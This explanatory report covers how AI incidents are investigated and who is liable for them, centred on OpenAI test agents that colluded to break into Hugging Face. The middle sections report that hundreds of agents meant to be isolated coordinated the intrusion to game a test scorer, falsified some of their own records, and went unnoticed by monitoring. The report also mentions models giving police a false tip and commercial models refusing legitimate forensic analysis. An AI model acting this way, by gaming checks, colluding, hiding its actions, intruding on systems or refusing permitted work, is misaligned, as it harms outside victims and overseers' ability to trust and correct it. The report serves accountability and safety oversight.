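Both companies may have a good defence, because the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The companies' argument is stronger for the unreleased prototype that apparently did most of the hacking than for any model already on sale.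 If the argument succeeds, the EU's main AI regulator would have little power over incidents that begin inside a developer's own test environment, even when they harm many outsiders.

The US government has so far relied on warnings. On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the warning came after Anthropic revealed that its models had given the police a false tip during a test.

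The warning has no legal force of its own, because a presidential task force cannot create a duty to report or a fine for not reporting. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems. Companies still have some reason to take the warning seriously, because another leader is Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission can compel documents and sue firms that deceive consumers. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Its recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report incidents and how the government responds, according to *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

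Congressional committees can also investigate and compel testimony, but they are poorly equipped to read thousands of agent transcripts. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with answers due by 1 October, to prepare for a subcommittee inquiry, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A bill described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) would make developers report dangerous capabilities.

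### How air-accident investigation works

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents but does not regulate or punish. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly because the board may have to criticise that department. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, examine wreckage and inspect company records, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes what it considers the probable cause and recommends changes. The department must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it.

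Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report in a civil lawsuit for damages. This makes it easier for companies and witnesses to cooperate, because courts can't use the board's conclusion to decide who pays. Courts can generally admit the investigators' separate factual reports, which contain measurements, recordings and test results, but a victim's lawyer has to find another expert to explain the cause.

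The board also lets aircraft makers and airlines join an investigation as "parties" and supply engineers who know the equipment. Lawyers, insurers and people bringing claims cannot take part. The board writes the analysis itself because a maker's engineers may try to steer the inquiry away from their own product.

Much of this would suit AI. But an aircraft crash is hard to hide, whereas the only people who notice an AI incident may work for the firm that caused it. An AI board would therefore need a reporting duty much wider than existing ones. The line between facts and conclusions would also be harder to draw. The command an agent sent is a fact, but a finding that its training had rewarded similar behaviour might rest on weeks of experiments and much judgement. Courts would have to decide whether they could use such a finding.

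The US has already tried a weaker version for cyberattacks. In 2022 the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which included officials and industry experts but could not compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. DiMolfetta (2026) reports on a bipartisan bill in Congress that would create a cyber and AI review board. The new board would be much stronger if the law gave it subpoena powers and protected its members from dismissal.

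### METR's proposal and its first trial

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a procedure for investigating incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the procedure, in which developers would log all such incidents and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases at four large developers.

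An investigation would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. It would then look for the root cause, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. For a deeper inquiry, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they conducted a narrower one.

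OpenAI then allowed a much smaller investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises, mostly on events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had planned two days but invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. The investigators could not run the model that did most of the hacking, so they could not do one of the main things METR had asked for. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to that model too.

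Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigation didn't cover why the behaviour arose. One argued that the report was not truly independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time, and wanted legislation to require investigations after sufficiently severe incidents. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. That is reassuring about this report, but it doesn't answer the objection about access.

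### Cost, secrecy and too few investigators

Investigations of this kind are expensive. According to the same discussion, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at list prices, at OpenAI's expense, to study roughly a week of activity. A small company like PocketOS could not afford that. A levy on the largest developers could pay for a public board without making it depend on the firm under investigation. Controlled reruns, which Wang and colleagues used on earlier agent failures, would be enough for many ordinary incidents and need no access to a developer's records.

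Developers also worry about their secrets, since an investigator who reads training data may learn how to build a competing model. This concern supports limiting publication and having investigators work on the developer's premises, but it is a weak argument for keeping evidence from an official board, because the NTSB already handles trade secrets under legal limits on disclosure. A board without enough experts might borrow engineers from rival companies, but that would put developers' secrets at greater risk.

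The shortage of investigators is the hardest objection to answer. Two of the three investigators at OpenAI came from METR, which also tests OpenAI's models before release. The team had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively, and a second analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators found no evidence that either had done this on purpose. A board could reduce the risk by having models from different developers read the same transcripts, but it would still need people who can tell which model is right when they disagree.

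Training those people will take years. Legislators could protect the evidence much sooner by requiring developers to preserve every model involved in a serious incident and keep it runnable by official investigators.

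## How well have investigators reconstructed real incidents?

Three well-documented incidents left plenty of data, but in each case a company whose conduct was in question held most of it. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

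| | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Sensor data, object labels, the software's plans, video of the road and the operator | Video, vehicle data, staff messages | A log of the intrusion; the agents' transcripts and messages |
| Who held them | Uber, plus a short separate record in Volvo's control modules | Cruise | Hugging Face held the log, OpenAI the transcripts |
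| Main investigators | The US safety board | Two firms that Cruise hired, and several regulators | Both companies, and three researchers whom OpenAI invited |
| Time to establish the facts | 20 months to the final report | Cruise's leaders knew the main fact by the next morning; the public report took nearly four months | A week from the end of the intrusion to identifying the source; six weeks to the main reports |
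| Still unknown | What led the software to choose each label | Exactly what officials saw; what GM's managers discussed | How training produced the behaviour |

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk, when a car driven by Uber's software hit her at 39 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

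The safety board's final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline built from data the car had stored. The software gave each object it detected a label and a predicted path. For Herzberg, it recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
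| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around it |
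| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane the whole time, but after each change the software treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along with the traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

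The one-second pause in braking, which Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms, looks like the obvious culprit. The stored speeds allow a rough check. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the braking could build up by at most 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. Suppose it had started to brake 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first labelled her a bicycle. The car was then travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 m/s, and would have needed this distance to stop:

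While braking builds up: 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 ≈ 26 m

At full braking: (19.9 − 5 × 1.4²/2)² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 m

That makes about 42 metres, and the car was still about 50 metres from the point of impact. If it had instead started braking at 1.2 seconds, without the pause but under the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. So the lost positions and the limits on braking mattered more than the pause.

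Few investigators of AI incidents get data good enough for this kind of arithmetic. These investigators did, but much of it came from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and a playback of the sensor readings, and one of its executives served in the board's working group on the car's automation, alongside an adviser from Volvo. The investigators could partly check Uber's data against Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. The modules' records matched Uber's figures for the car's movements but could not confirm the labels.

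Video helped investigators test the operator's account. She told them that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's screen and had not used her phones until she called 911, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The camera facing her showed that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The system's screen was higher up, and its log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her.

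The video of the road was less reliable. When investigators returned at the same time of night, they could see considerably further than the footage suggested. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable for any driver.

### From the software to the company

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also looked beyond the operator and the flaws in the software, and asked why Uber had let one person's attention become the main protection against software that the company expected to fail sometimes.

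Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving and did not fully replace them. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but its software did not warn her when the one-second pause began. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, and the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, as Fortune (2019) reported.

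People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, a tendency safety researchers call automation complacency. The board found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

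These findings are more useful for preventing another death than the table of labels. No sensor recorded them, so the investigators needed information about how Uber ran its tests as well as the car's data.

The timeline gives each label but not what in the sensor readings led the software to choose it. Because of a slight communication delay, the board also could not tell whether the car had begun to slow before the operator grabbed the wheel. Uber told the board that, by its own assessment, its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

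### What Cruise showed regulators

The physical facts of the San Francisco crash were fairly easy to establish. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, gave the same explanation as Cruise's own engineers.

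Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and its leaders were discussing it by the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials that day.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had happened at those meetings. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's findings in January 2024. Cruise staff had played the full video, or tried to, and had planned to let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise had assumed that officials would ask questions after watching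 the video, but officials who had not seen the car drag the woman had no reason to ask about it.

Cruise also gave other audiences an incomplete account. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting her. Cruise gave journalists a similar version before it knew about the dragging and did not correct it afterwards, because it was preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the accident. InsideEVs reports that the state's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis, alleged that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging and given it no video.

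The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driving its cars anywhere in the US and recalled its software. Its chief executive and chief product officer resigned in November, and in December it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Nine more employees, including leaders from its legal and government affairs teams, left that month. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Omitting the dragging probably did Cruise more damage than the crash, because regaining regulators' trust would take longer than the weeks needed to fix the software.

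Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. These findings were harsh, given that Cruise was paying the firm. But the legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Cruise's parent company, GM, was also a client, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. An independent body would have been more likely to ask what GM knew.

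In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Few readers of Quinn Emanuel's January findings would have expected this admission, although it concerned a written report and much of the law firm's work concerned the meetings. A report that a company commissions can still help regulators. When Cruise offered to settle the utilities commission's case, a judge ordered it to file Quinn Emanuel's report with its motion, according to Cruise's notice to the commission.

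### Who attacked Hugging Face?

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company recovered a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

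Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's commercial models, which refused much of this work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log to another company. Other investigators should probably set up such a model before an incident.

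However, Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the log. When it announced the intrusion, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it. OpenAI had the missing information but did not know it was relevant.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main activity begins among agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI |
| 9 | The attack begins, according to Hugging Face's timeline |
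| 11 to 13 | The intrusion peaks, and Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own report, as summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face might have had a nearly complete list of the attacker's actions without knowing who the attacker was.

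The victim's log also contained little evidence of motive. The agents' own transcripts, which only OpenAI had, later indicated that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. The accepted explanation in July had been that they were looking for the answers. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acted, but here it was extensive and consistent with the agents' actions and their messages to one another.

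### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI let three outsiders read those transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and colleagues set out the terms in their report.

OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement also limited them to seven questions:

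- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed, a question that OpenAI asked them to add

The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, why OpenAI's safeguards had failed, or how well the company had responded. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the scope and terms of the inquiry. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts.

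The evidence was still unusually extensive for this field. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit.

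To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true figure could be noticeably lower. The agents had also falsified some of their own records.

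The investigators had no access to the unreleased prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they could not do a controlled rerun to test how it would have behaved under slightly different conditions. That would have been the best way to check their explanation of the motive.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One AI analyst missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of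 these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. They expect their report to contain other mistakes they have not found.

Even so, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30–40% of its targets. In OpenAI's analysis, the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another (Forlini). That is good evidence that impossible tasks pushed the agents towards cheating, but it doesn't explain why so many joined an attack that they recognised in their reasoning as outside their task. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators were not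 allowed to pursue this. They also never found out why a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, which helped end the attack.

### Was the arrangement good enough?

METR argues in its defence that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to punish those that volunteer information. It points out that OpenAI brought in the investigators during its own inquiry, answered their questions and gave them more data on request. METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent".

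The investigators wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Nothing suggests that they hid anything important, but readers cannot tell what those judgement calls were.

Critics direct most of their complaints at OpenAI. Kahn asks why the company allowed investigators only six days, excluded the events before and after the attack, and withheld the main model. He cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argues that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation like this. Kahn also asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. This question goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the 10% is the investigators' estimate of what was missing from the material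 they had, and they attribute the gaps partly to technical resets during the agents' work.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI raise a more basic objection: as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their argument for a federal body that could compel evidence. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a senator asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. The senator also cited a *Time* report quoting an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If the employee is right, the excluded question of whether there was a wider pattern was one of the most important.

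An investigation can still be sound when it depends on a company for data. The safety board relied on Uber for most of its technical data in Tempe, and let an Uber executive join its working group. But the board chose its own questions, so when the data showed that the software kept relabelling a pedestrian, it could also ask about the switched-off automatic braking, the missing second operator and the lack of a safety plan. The equivalent questions for OpenAI are why its monitoring missed the intrusion for so long and why the test continued. METR and Redwood were right to accept the access they were offered, but it sets a poor precedent if companies can exclude such questions. OpenAI's own report discusses the failure of its monitoring, but the outside investigators did not see that report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

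## Who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm?

Investigators can establish that a medical device suggested 40 units of insulin instead of 4 and that a nurse gave the dose, but this doesn't determine who owes the patient money. A court decides that by asking whether the patient can prove a specific legal claim against a person or company. The AI system can't be the defendant because it is not a legal person and owns nothing.

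### What a claimant must prove

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | A duty of care, a breach of it, causation, and damage of a kind the law compensates |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, and often the seller | A defect in the product, causation, and damage |
| Liability for others | An employer or principal | A wrong by an employee or agent, in the course of the job or within the agent's authority |
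| Misstatement | Whoever made the statement | A careless false statement, a duty towards the claimant, reasonable reliance, and loss |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A promise, a breach, and loss |
| Discrimination law | An employer, lender or landlord, and sometimes its agent | Worse treatment because of a characteristic such as race or age, or a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good enough reason |

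In the insulin case, the patient could argue that a careful nurse would have questioned a dose ten times too high. If the argument succeeds, the hospital has to pay as the nurse's employer, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The hospital may also have been careless itself, for example by switching off a dose limit.

A negligence claim against a developer is harder, because the court needs to know what a reasonable developer would have done. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

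B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. For new systems nobody may know P, and few settled standards exist. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises a warning by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once the industry has firm standards.

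Product liability avoids part of this problem because it is usually strict. The patient would have to prove that the device was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The difference is smaller in practice, because a court judging a design often has to ask whether the maker should have chosen a safer one. A car is clearly a product, but US courts have disagreed about whether software sold by itself is one.

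### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined cruise control with automatic steering, but the driver was supposed to keep watching the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph, above the cruise control's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

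According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), both sides agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. They also agreed that Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision, with a visual alert but no recorded reason. They disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking.

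McGee was obviously at fault. He admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. But in the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Its manual said the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let him use it on a two-lane country road.

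Benavides's estate and Angulo brought four claims against Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and manufacturing defect before trial, leaving defective design and failure to warn. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, reports that the misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the plaintiffs no direct duty. Such claims are generally weak for bystanders, who usually haven't read or relied on anything the manufacturer said. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Bloom did not consider McGee automatically the only person responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

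Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The plaintiffs said the car should have been designed to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, check with a camera that the driver was watching, and brake automatically for obstacles outside the lane.

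Tesla (2025) replied that no car in the world had all of these in 2019 and that none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for threats that aren't there and cause other collisions. Both warn that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one makes them liable for not adding more.

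Those arguments are good about the braking but much weaker about the block on unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs' own engineer had not firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. But the car already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it could evidently tell the roads apart, and Tesla's manual told drivers not to use the steering feature on such roads. The plaintiffs had difficulty proving causation. Their experts conceded that a block would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and he could have dropped his phone in any car. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, as investigators had found of the operator in Tempe.

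### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

The best evidence was a file Tesla calls a snapshot, which holds what the car's cameras and other systems registered before a crash. The car sent the file to Tesla's servers shortly after the collision and, once they confirmed receipt, marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how investigators and the plaintiffs spent more than five years without the file.

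About two months after the crash, a highway patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told the investigator the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer holding the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its index by two identifiers, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the highway patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the one that held the snapshot. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected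 that this could destroy the evidence, and both sides agreed to let him work from a copy. Within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, these detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said that other records, which Tesla handed over late, showed its radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, or about 3.8 seconds, away. An alarm at 1.9 seconds would have given a man reaching for the floor almost no chance to react, but one at 3.8 seconds might have helped him. Tesla's lawyer called the snapshot "amazingly helpful" because, in his view, it proved that an attentive driver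 would have had time to react.

The plaintiffs asked Judge Bloom to penalize Tesla for hiding evidence by ruling against it by default, or at least by treating Autopilot as defective. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data. In October 2025, another judge found "willful" violations by Tesla in a different Florida case about a fatal crash, as Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* shows. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes that finding to the Benavides case.

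Future claimants may not be able to recover this kind of data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

### The verdict, the arithmetic and the appeal

Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and assessed the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owes only its own share:

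0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The reported awards support this figure. Tesla's court filing puts Angulo's losses at $70 million, and 33% of that is $23.1 million. Adding the $19.5 million that Carrier Management (2026) reports for Benavides's estate gives $42.6 million. Tesla's filing gives a slightly low figure of $42.3 million, while Marquette Law School (2025) reports a judgment of more than $42 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, bringing the total to $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million.

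McGee's share of the losses is $86.43 million. He had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla does not have to cover any of his share that he didn't pay.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, partly because the jury had heard so much about the missing data. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts as saying that the jury understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up. If the jurors did think that, Tesla has a serious complaint, because Bloom had not found that there was a cover-up. Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

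The amount of the punitive damages is also in dispute. Florida law generally caps them at three times the compensation. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, it is $387 million, and the award is well within it. Tesla argues that the cap applies only to its own share of the compensation, and that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the lower cap.

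| Possible outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla wins outright | None | None | None |

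Tesla would therefore need to overturn most or all of the punitive award to pay less than the settlement it refused. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending; its latest entry is dated 9 July 2026.

### Companies bound by what their systems say

Jake Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation fared better than that of Benavides's family because he had relied on the false statement himself. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

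Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. According to the tribunal's summary, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. He won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the case.

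In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) sees Moffatt's case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots. The reasoning is persuasive, but a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt's claim was also unusually easy to prove because he had a screenshot of the conversation.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A traditional search result mostly points to someone else's writing, but an AI summary is a new text, and no outside author is responsible for its mistakes.

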